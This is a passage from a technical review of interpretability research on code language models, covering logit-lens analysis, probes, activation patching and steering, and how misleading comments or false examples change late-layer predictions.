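| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Loops written out | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

How the model fails depends on what makes a program harder. Going from two arithmetic steps to four raised the overprocessed share from 25.4% to 47.5%, so the model more often lost an answer that had been ready. Going from one function call to three raised the unresolved share from 19.1% to 57.4%, so fewer answers became ready at all. Among all unresolved programs, the model still gave the correct digit 17.7% of the time, presumably by using the code in ways that context-stripped decoding rules out.

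Chen and colleagues used three interventions to test whether these stages affect the model's output. They first copied states into a neutral prompt, `# The value of x is "`, and let the model predict any token. Averaged over the six families, the rate of correct answers was 21.2 percentage points higher with states from the layer of readiness than with states from two to eight layers earlier. This supports the idea that something changes at the layer of readiness, but the neutral prompt is almost the same as the one that defines readiness. Even with states from that layer, the transfer worked in only 20–44% of cases.

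For overprocessed programs, they took the state from the layer of readiness and blended it into the state two layers later, with a weight of 0.3. They did the same to resolved programs as a control:

| Program family | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Correct answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 67.3 | 96.0 |
| Arithmetic | 39.6 | 60.0 |
| Conditionals | 52.2 | 92.0 |
| Nested function calls | 36.7 | 70.8 |
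| Loops | 45.8 | 68.0 |
| Loops written out | 44.9 | 76.0 |

The earlier state can evidently help restore the answer, but the intervention also introduces errors. In arithmetic, it corrected 40% of the wrong answers and spoiled 40% of the correct ones. For unresolved programs, blending the first state that the probe could read into a layer near the end corrected 22–38% of the answers, while the controls kept 84–100% of theirs. For some unresolved programs, the model therefore had useful information that it hadn't turned into an answer in time.

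Chen and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate roughly where the model loses the correct answer. In 82 overprocessed programs where the model output a wrong digit, they found the layer from which that digit stayed ahead of the correct one. In 65 of the programs, this layer was among the last six (22 to 27). The reversal may happen earlier than this suggests. If the lens shows no clear preference before layer 22, the measured layer is only where the wrong digit gained a stable lead, and the correct digit may never have had a stable lead under the lens. Removing the part of the attention output that favoured the wrong digit at that layer corrected 13.4% of the answers, and doing the same to the feed-forward output corrected 15.9%. Removing a random direction corrected none.

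The component behind the crossing was more often attention in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models and more often feed-forward blocks in Llama and DeepSeek-Coder. The lens failed a check that it reproduce at least 90% of final outputs for four of the 16 models, so their results on this point aren't reliable.

The study also compared loops with the same loops written out, using programs that update two variables. The two versions looked alike until layer 21, after which the loop version favoured the correct digit more strongly. Copying the feed-forward outputs at layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the written-out run closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's logit but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. At layer 26 alone, copying the output from the matching loop closed 59.8% of the gap, while copying one from an unrelated program closed 29.5%, so about half of the layer 26 effect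 may not be specific to the matching pair.

None of these programs contains a misleading cue. Some include irrelevant variables, but their names are random and nothing describes the code falsely. The study shows that a model can have a usable execution-consistent answer and still output something else. It does not test whether a false comment causes this, or whether the model would then output the cue-consistent digit.

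To extend the method to conflicts, researchers would have to track both answers, since the cue-consistent one may also become available and ready. They would also need more than two possible answers, or a stricter rule than taking the first correct layer. Independent random guesses would hit the correct answer within three layers 27% of the time with ten equally likely digits, but 87.5% of the time with `True` and `False`. If the misleading cue is the function's name, they would also have to remove it from the final question, because otherwise the cue remains when the code is removed.

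### False examples and late errors

The idea that late layers can turn a right answer into a wrong one is older than the work on code. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In the misleading prompts, every example had a wrong label, and examples of the same class all had the same wrong label. The researchers used the logit lens to calculate accuracy at each layer across 14 text datasets.

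True and false examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers. The two curves then separated at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with true examples but fell with false ones, so a middle layer could be more accurate than the last. The table compares the full models with versions in which the researchers switched off the later layers:

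| Model (last active layer) | False examples: full → shortened | True examples: full → shortened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (16) | 37.4% → 47.7% | 65.5% → 64.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (30) | 42.0% → 44.6% | 54.2% → 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (32) | 45.2% → 46.1% | 61.7% → 62.2% |

Only GPT-J gained much. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the gain for GPT-NeoX could be due to chance. In GPT-J, switching off just the late attention heads worked as well as removing whole layers (47.6%), while switching off just the late feed-forward blocks had almost no effect (38.0%).

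Halawi and colleagues traced part of the accuracy loss to false induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copies what came next. In these prompts, false induction heads attend to the labels of earlier items from the same class and promote the label they find, even if it is wrong. Removing five such heads from GPT-J, chosen using a separate toy dataset, reduced the accuracy gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9%, with little loss on true examples. When only half the labels were false, the average reduction was about 15%. A false comment above `compute` is different because the prompt contains no earlier `False` to copy. These heads would be more likely to matter in a prompt with several wrong unit tests.

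Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, created a conflict within the prompt by mixing one false example with true ones. The false example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points across two tasks and four models. In one task, the model had to work out which arithmetic operator the examples used. When the false example turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B used the false example's operator 81% of the time.

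Linear probes detected both operators most clearly in the early to middle layers, but under the logit lens neither had much probability until the late layers. In the last layer of the published lens results, the correct operator had a probability of 0.39 and the false one 0.22. Without the false example, the probabilities were 0.53 and 0.00. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises in one phase and is resolved in another. The difference in depth is weak evidence for this on its own, because a probe can usually detect information in earlier layers than the logit lens can, even without a conflict. Their attention-head experiments add some support, since they found early to middle heads that were sensitive to the false example and late heads that then reduced support for the correct answer. Removing a few of these heads improved performance by over 10%.

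The layer at which successful and failed runs begin to differ also depends on the task. *Semantic Gravity Wells* finds that when a 28-layer model is told to avoid a particular word, the runs differ only from layer 22 onwards, much later than in GPT-J.

If later layers add the error, stopping early might avoid it. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) let a model answer at the first layer where its most probable option passes a confidence threshold. If no layer passes, the model answers again without the added context. They use sample data to set a threshold that keeps the average performance loss from the context within a chosen limit on similar prompts. The method stayed within that limit on eight classification tasks and one question-answering task. It doesn't allow exits in the first half of the network,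 because early layers were often confident in wrong answers.

Neither Halawi and colleagues nor Wynn and colleagues tested code. Chen and colleagues showed that code models can lose a usable answer in their late layers, but their prompts had no misleading cue, so late loss in code with such a cue remains untested. Early exit would also need a different fallback for code, because removing all the context from `assert compute(4) ==` would remove the function itself. The second attempt would have to leave out only the comment. Wynn and colleagues name prompts that mix helpful and harmful context as a problem for future work, and a correct function under a false comment is one such prompt.

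### Reading a token too early

Errors can also occur when information arrives in the wrong order. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, begin with the word "bank" in a story about someone going fishing. To answer correctly whether the person can use a cash machine there, the model first has to add the fishing context to its state at "bank", then pass that state to the question's tokens. Both steps run through the same layers. If the question's tokens receive the state at "bank" before it represents a riverbank, the model may answer as if the bank were a financial institution. Lepori and colleagues call this the race conditions hypothesis, after software errors that depend on the order in which parallel operations finish.

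The researchers tested it on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, with ambiguous words, renamed capital cities and stereotyped professions. Inserting unrelated sentences into the prompts made the model much less accurate. The logit lens could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones only from about layer 20 onward. When the researchers blocked attention to the relevant cue in groups of five layers, accuracy fell only if the blocked layers were in the first half of the network. Information that reached the state at "bank" after that seemed to come too late to affect the answer.

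The best evidence comes from patching between layers, where copying the state at "bank" from a late layer into an earlier layer of the same prompt corrected many wrong answers. This still worked when the researchers held the copied state fixed in the layers between, so the improvement didn't come from extra processing. They counted a success if any combination of layers worked, which inflates the results, but adding random noise in about 200 attempts as a baseline helped far less. However, the noise was small, and states from an unrelated prompt would have been a harder test.

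The comment may have too much influence on the answer in `compute` if the final `==` reads the state at `0` before that state represents the complete test. If so, copying the state at `0` from a later layer into an earlier one should move the answer towards `True`. Doing the same at `odd` would reveal nothing about the code, because the code comes later in the prompt. If the error instead comes from late heads that promote the comment's answer, copying the state at `0` should have little effect, and removing those heads should reduce the error.

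### The even/odd example, layer by layer

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a 28-layer model that completes `assert compute(4) ==` when the comment wrongly has "odd". All the measurements are at the final `==`, and a positive margin favours `True`, the execution-consistent answer:

| After layer | Lens margin, "odd" comment | Lens margin, "even" comment | Probe: probability that the code returns `True` | Context-stripped margin | Recovery score |
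|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.52 | −0.1 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.97 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 24 | −0.6 | 1.9 | 0.93 | −0.4 | 0.90 |
| 28 (last) | −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.88 | −2.0 | 1.00 |

The logit lens shows `True` ahead at layers 16 and 20, then `False` at layer 24. Comparing the two comments also places the critical layer between 20 and 24. The probe can read the code's result clearly from layer 10 to the end, even though the model answers `False`. The first-correct rule counts the answer as available at layer 4, where the value is 0.52, barely above chance.

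Context-stripped decoding first favours `True` at layer 16. Chen and colleagues would call this program overprocessed, because the correct answer became ready and the model then lost it. In the last row, the context-stripped margin equals the lens margin because no layers remain and the stripped prompt in this example favours neither answer.

The recovery score comes from copying the state at `==` from the "even" run into the "odd" run. Copying at layer 20 gives a score of 0.35, because later layers can still read "odd" from earlier tokens. The final margin rises only from −2.0 to about −0.8, so the answer stays `False`. At layer 24 the score is 0.90, and the answer changes to `True`. Most of the comment's effect therefore reaches the final token between these two layers. This is consistent with the late peaks that Abdelsalam and colleagues found at the readout position.

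The result of early exit depends on the threshold. A margin of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 if only the two answers are considered. Among the layers shown, a threshold of 0.85 would stop the model at layer 20 with the answer `True`. No layer reaches 0.90, so at that threshold the model would have to be run again without the comment.

The lead for `True` in the middle layers could still be a default, like the preference for "positive" in the sentiment task. The version with altered code, where `compute(4)` returns `False` under an "even" comment, can test this. If the lens ranks `False` above `True` at layer 20 in that version, the prediction in the middle layers depends on the code. If it ranks `True` higher again, the lead in the table is not evidence that the middle layers had computed what the function returns.

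## Does changing the located layers correct the prediction?

If a layer holds the information that separates a right answer from a wrong one, adding that information to a failing prompt should correct the answer. Activation steering tests this. The researcher collects pairs of prompts, one on which the model succeeds and one on which it fails, and averages the difference between their hidden states at layer l:

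v(l) = (1/N) × Σ [h(l) on success i − h(l) on failure i]

N is the number of pairs. On a new failing prompt, the researcher adds this steering vector and lets the later layers run as usual:

h′(l) = h(l) + α·v(l)

Here α sets the strength. Repeating this at every layer shows what share of the failures each layer's vector corrects.

A patched state comes from one partner prompt and may already contain that prompt's answer, whereas a steering vector is an average over many other programs, so it mainly contains what the successes have in common. If the correct answer is `True` in half of the pairs and `False` in the other half, the parts that promote each answer largely cancel. If the correct answer is always `True`, the vector may simply promote `True`.

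In experiments by Bae and colleagues, steering models between a note in the prompt and their parametric knowledge changed only a minority of answers. Steering has much larger effects on type prediction.

### Correcting type predictions

In the final version of their study (November 2025), Lucchetti and Guha tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two sizes of StarCoderBase, CodeLlama Instruct, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Llama 3.2 Instruct. They began with real Python and TypeScript files and selected the type annotations that a model predicted correctly. They then made random edits to each program, none of which changed what it does, until the prediction became wrong. An edit could rename a function argument, delete another annotation, rename a class or other user-defined type, or give a built-in type a new name.

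Each test set contained 100 of these failures, and no correct type appeared more than four times. The vectors came from the state at the last token before the missing type in hundreds of other pairs, balanced in the same way. Because the test sets contained only failures, accuracy without steering was zero.

Steering worked best in the later middle layers. Adding vectors to five adjacent layers corrected 50–60% of the TypeScript failures that came from a mixture of all the edits, depending on the model, and up to 80% of failures when the edits only renamed types. With 100 prompts per test set, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the difference between a model at 50% and one at 60% may not be real.

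Steering five layers corrected more failures than steering one or three. The number of layers made little difference for renamed types but a large one for deleted annotations. Lucchetti and Guha suggested in an earlier version of their paper that models refine their representation of the task over several layers. A simpler explanation is that five additions change the state more in total than one does. Another is that the effect of a single addition may fade. *Stories in Space* (2026), a natural-language study, found that the effect of steering at one layer disappeared within a few layers, while the effect of steering a range of layers lasted until the output. The advantage of five layers is therefore weak evidence that type prediction itself takes five layers.

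Vectors built from TypeScript corrected Python predictions nearly as well as vectors built from Python, and vice versa. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap between languages for insecure uses of cryptography. They built each vector by subtracting the average state for an insecure program from the average for its repaired version. Vectors for the same kind of repair in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61–0.69 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.10–0.13 for different repairs in the same language. Adding one shared direction per model raised the proportion of secure programs by 5 to 15 percentage points across four languages.

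Lucchetti and Guha also tried a random vector in place of the steering vector. It corrected few predictions, so disturbing the model isn't enough to correct them. Steering worked about as well on new programs as on those used to build the vector, so its effect wasn't limited to those programs. Putting two solved examples of edited programs in the prompt almost always helped less than steering.

Steering corrected a smaller share of failures when more of the original predictions, though counted as wrong, passed the type-checker (correlation −0.69 across 70 combinations of model, language and edit). Many of those predictions were valid but less specific than the type in the file, such as `any`, or `dict` instead of `Config`. Some of the failures that remained after steering are therefore not errors about the program's behaviour.

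### A mechanism that fails to activate?

Lucchetti and Guha consider two explanations for the original errors. The model may have no robust mechanism for working out types and rely on surface features such as names, or it may have one that fails to activate on unusual code. They argue for the second, because a model can't be steered towards an ability it lacks.

The argument has some force, because the same vector corrects predictions of many different types and so can't be supplying each answer. The model must find the specific type in the prompt or in its own memory. The layers where the vector works best also fit Variengien and Winsor's finding that the middle layers at the last token hold the request and later layers retrieve the answer. The vector may restore a request that the edits disrupted, such as "name this argument's type".

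But steering can succeed without a mechanism that is either on or off. The procedure stops at the first edit that makes the prediction wrong, so many of these prompts are probably barely past the point of failure. Suppose the correct type led by 0.5 logits before the last edit and trails by 0.2 after it. A vector that adds 0.3 logits to the correct type's margin corrects the answer, even if the model was just adding up weak hints from names and usage.

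Another possibility is that the vectors help the model recall the original file. Most of the models had seen the original files in training, but not the edited versions, so the average difference between a model's activations on the two could include a direction for familiar code. Testing the vectors on programs written after the models' training would separate recall from type reasoning.

The vector may also steer the model away from common mistakes. The balancing covers only the correct types, so if many failures are invented class names, subtracting their states could discourage invented names in general. A random vector wouldn't have this effect, so a better control would be a vector built from failures with the same wrong answers in a different task.

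The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that these models had lost all usable information about the type. It doesn't show that they work out types from how the code uses a variable. Because most of the edits only remove helpful cues, it also provides little evidence about misleading ones.

### Switching comments on and off

Imani and colleagues used a related method on comments in Java. They studied three Qwen models (a code model, a general-purpose model and a reasoning model), each with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. For every layer, they trained a linear classifier on the state at the last token to distinguish files with comments from the same files without them. They also trained classifiers for Javadoc, inline comments and multiline comments.

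With only 15 pairs of examples, the median accuracy across layers was above 90% in all three models. At least half of the layers passed 90%, so a single peak in accuracy would be weak evidence of location, as in Di Cicco's experiment. In the code model, the classifier for Javadoc reached a median of 96% with 76 pairs, while the classifiers for inline and multiline comments reached only 84% with all the training data. File length may explain part of these results, because removing comments shortens a file, and removing Javadoc usually shortens it more than removing one inline comment.

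To switch a concept on or off, the researchers shifted the hidden state along the classifier's direction until its predicted probability was 0.99 or 0.01. If w and b are the classifier's weights and constant, the smallest shift that does this has the length

ε = (t − w·h − b) / ‖w‖

where t is 4.6 for "on" and −4.6 for "off", the log-odds of the two probabilities. They did this at every layer where the classifier's accuracy exceeded 84%. They had set that threshold at the lowest of the median accuracies, so each experiment changed roughly half of the layers or more. The results can show whether the direction affects the output, but not which layers matter.

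The study reports changes in performance from −90% to +67%, both of which are relative changes on small samples. The +67% comes from translating Java to Python, where the general-purpose model translated three of 12 programs correctly (25%) with the Javadoc concept on and five (41.7%) with it off.

The −90% result comes from a task in which the model revises code after a reviewer's comment. Turning off the multiline concept lowered the reasoning model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, from 70.6 to 6.9. But when the researchers trimmed irrelevant text from the start and end of the outputs, turning off the concept raised the score from 72.4 to 82.2. The model was apparently still writing good code but surrounding it with extra text.

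If the direction represents comments, switching it on and off should tend to have opposite effects. In code revision, switching the general comment concept off cut the reasoning model's BLEU score by 89%, and switching it on cut the score by 88%. Translation to Python gave a mixed picture. The table shows the percentage of 43 programs that each model translated correctly:

| Model | Concept off, code with comments | Concept on, code without comments |
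|---|---|---|
| Code | 51.2 → 53.5 | 46.5 → 60.5 |
| General-purpose | 39.5 → 48.8 | 41.9 → 51.2 |
| Reasoning | 76.7 → 86.0 | 83.7 → 69.8 |

Switching a concept on and switching it off had opposite effects only in the reasoning model. In the other two models, both changes helped, which would be odd if they only made the model represent comments as present or absent. Code completion scores changed less, and switching a concept off usually lowered them.

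Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of this effect any disturbance could cause. Imani and colleagues considered that control unnecessary because earlier studies had successfully steered concepts such as safety. Those studies used different models and tasks, so they can't rule out general disruption here, and the missing control is a serious weakness.

In a final experiment, the researchers gave the models the same commented code with instructions for ten tasks. The classifiers' average reading was most often highest for summarisation and lowest for completion. The researchers interpret this as a difference in how much each task activates the concept. However, during summarisation, the general-purpose model's classifiers gave an average probability of only 0.25 that the code contained comments, although it did. The classifiers were trained on files without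 instructions and may not work reliably when an instruction is added.

The study also changes the apparent presence of comments, not their truth. In `compute`, "even" and "odd" are equally present as comments, so this direction doesn't have to distinguish between them. Switching it off might reduce a false comment's influence, but it could reduce a true comment's influence just as much.

### Where to edit and where information is stored

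Steering assumes that the best place to change a behaviour is where the model represents it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the corresponding assumption for facts stored in a model's weights. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J already predicted correctly, they used activation patching with a noisy prompt to find the layers that carried the fact. They then used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one feed-forward block, to replace the fact with a false one.

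The patching results did not predict which layer was best to edit. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger patching effects there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that edit scores varied little. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation could come from that one layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer left much more of the variation unexplained, yet patching results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The link between patching results and edit scores was strongest when the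 editing task used the same noisy prompts as the patching.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. If so, a successful edit shows where a change can determine the prediction, but it adds no support for the patching claim about where information travels in the unedited model. The patching and editing results can both be correct.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion for changes to attention heads. Following earlier work, they used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and steered them towards truthful answers. With vectors made from average differences, steering these heads worked far better than steering random ones, which seemed to confirm the location. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With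 these edits, random sets were often as effective as the chosen set, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. They also tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads was enough, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

This weakens the usual comparison with random locations. Average-difference vectors may fail at a location because they are noisy there, even though a better edit would succeed. The layer curves for type prediction have the same limitation because they show only where one kind of vector works. But a trained edit can introduce a new way to produce the answer, so its success at a random head doesn't show that the unedited model uses that head.

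Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location still matters in a more limited way. They agree that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to editing. They instead looked for the feed-forward blocks that first add a fact to the state, partly by finding where probe accuracy rises quickly. They fine-tuned only those blocks in three models to change which sport certain athletes play. On multiple-choice questions about the new facts, this method beat edits at other locations by more than 40%. They also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts. Up to 63% of the accuracy on the other half came back after edits at traced locations, compared with about 20% after edits with their method.

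The advantage was small when the edit covered every athlete in one sport at once, so it depends on the task. Still, the study suggests a better standard for judging edits to code models. Many edits might correct the model's prediction for `compute(4)` under one false comment, but an edit at the layers that represent the function's rule should also work when the comment is reworded, the input changes to 5, or the question asks for a description of the function.

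### Choosing a layer with a probe

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on emotions in models that process text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on audio and images were best at recognising emotion in text at layer 27, the last of its 28 layers (numbered from 0). Steering towards joy at that layer raised an external classifier's joy score by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55.

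The reported 26-fold gap compares steering one layer with steering four. Steering layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, although the confidence interval for this increase, based on 30 prompts, just included zero. Across three models, the best layers for steering were 48% to 74% of the way through the network, while the best layers for probing ranged from 29% to 100%.

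Other evidence is more favourable. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, measured how well the two sets of training examples separate along the steering vector itself:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(½(variance₁ + variance₂))

If the two means are 2 units apart and both standard deviations are 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. On multiple-choice questions about five behaviours, steering three natural-language models at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the best possible improvement. Trying the top three layers gave 97%.

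These results are compatible because a probe can use any direction that separates the examples, while d′ measures separation along the direction that the researcher will add when steering. Hundia and colleagues also left out the first ten layers, where steering rarely works. For speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit in one set-up (0.004) and a clear correlation in another (0.64). In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probe accuracy varied little from three-eighths of the way through the network onwards, so it was of little use for choosing a layer to steer.

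For code, Lu and colleagues used probes to choose which layers to steer, and still improved security in all five models. But the relations between their repair vectors were almost identical in neighbouring layers (similarity of at least 0.993), so the result points to a region of the network more than to a particular layer.

### Effects on prompts without a conflict

A vector that corrects failures may also break answers that were already right. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both effects in Gemma 2 2B. They found a direction associated with correct programs using a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to split a hidden state into many features, with few active at once. Steering the model by adding this direction at layer 16 fixed 4.04% of the incorrect solutions to basic Python problems and broke 14.66%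 of the correct ones. At those rates, steering on every prompt increases the number of correct solutions only if the model originally solves fewer than about 22% of the problems. Tahimic and Cheng therefore recommend steering only when another feature predicts an error.

The main type-prediction results cover only predictions the model got wrong, so they can't show how often steering makes correct predictions wrong. Suppose a model predicts 80 of 100 types correctly. Steering that corrects 55% of the 20 wrong predictions gains 11, but the gain disappears if it also makes 11 of the 80 correct ones wrong, or about 14%.

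The damage may also appear in behaviour that the researcher didn't measure. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour systematically changes others, and that these effects are highly asymmetric. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), interventions that seemed safe on standard benchmarks failed on adversarial prompts.

None of these studies steered a model that a false comment had misled. For `compute(4)`, such a test would again need all four combinations of comment and code. Suppose one vector only promotes `True`, while another reduces the comment's influence:

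| Comment | Code tests for | Correct answer | Vector that promotes `True` | Vector that reduces the comment's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "odd" | even | `True` | Helps | Helps |
| "even" | odd | `False` | Harms | Helps |
| "even" | even | `True` | No visible error | Should keep `True` |
| "odd" | odd | `False` | May cause an error | Should keep `False` |

A researcher who tested only the first row couldn't tell the two vectors apart.
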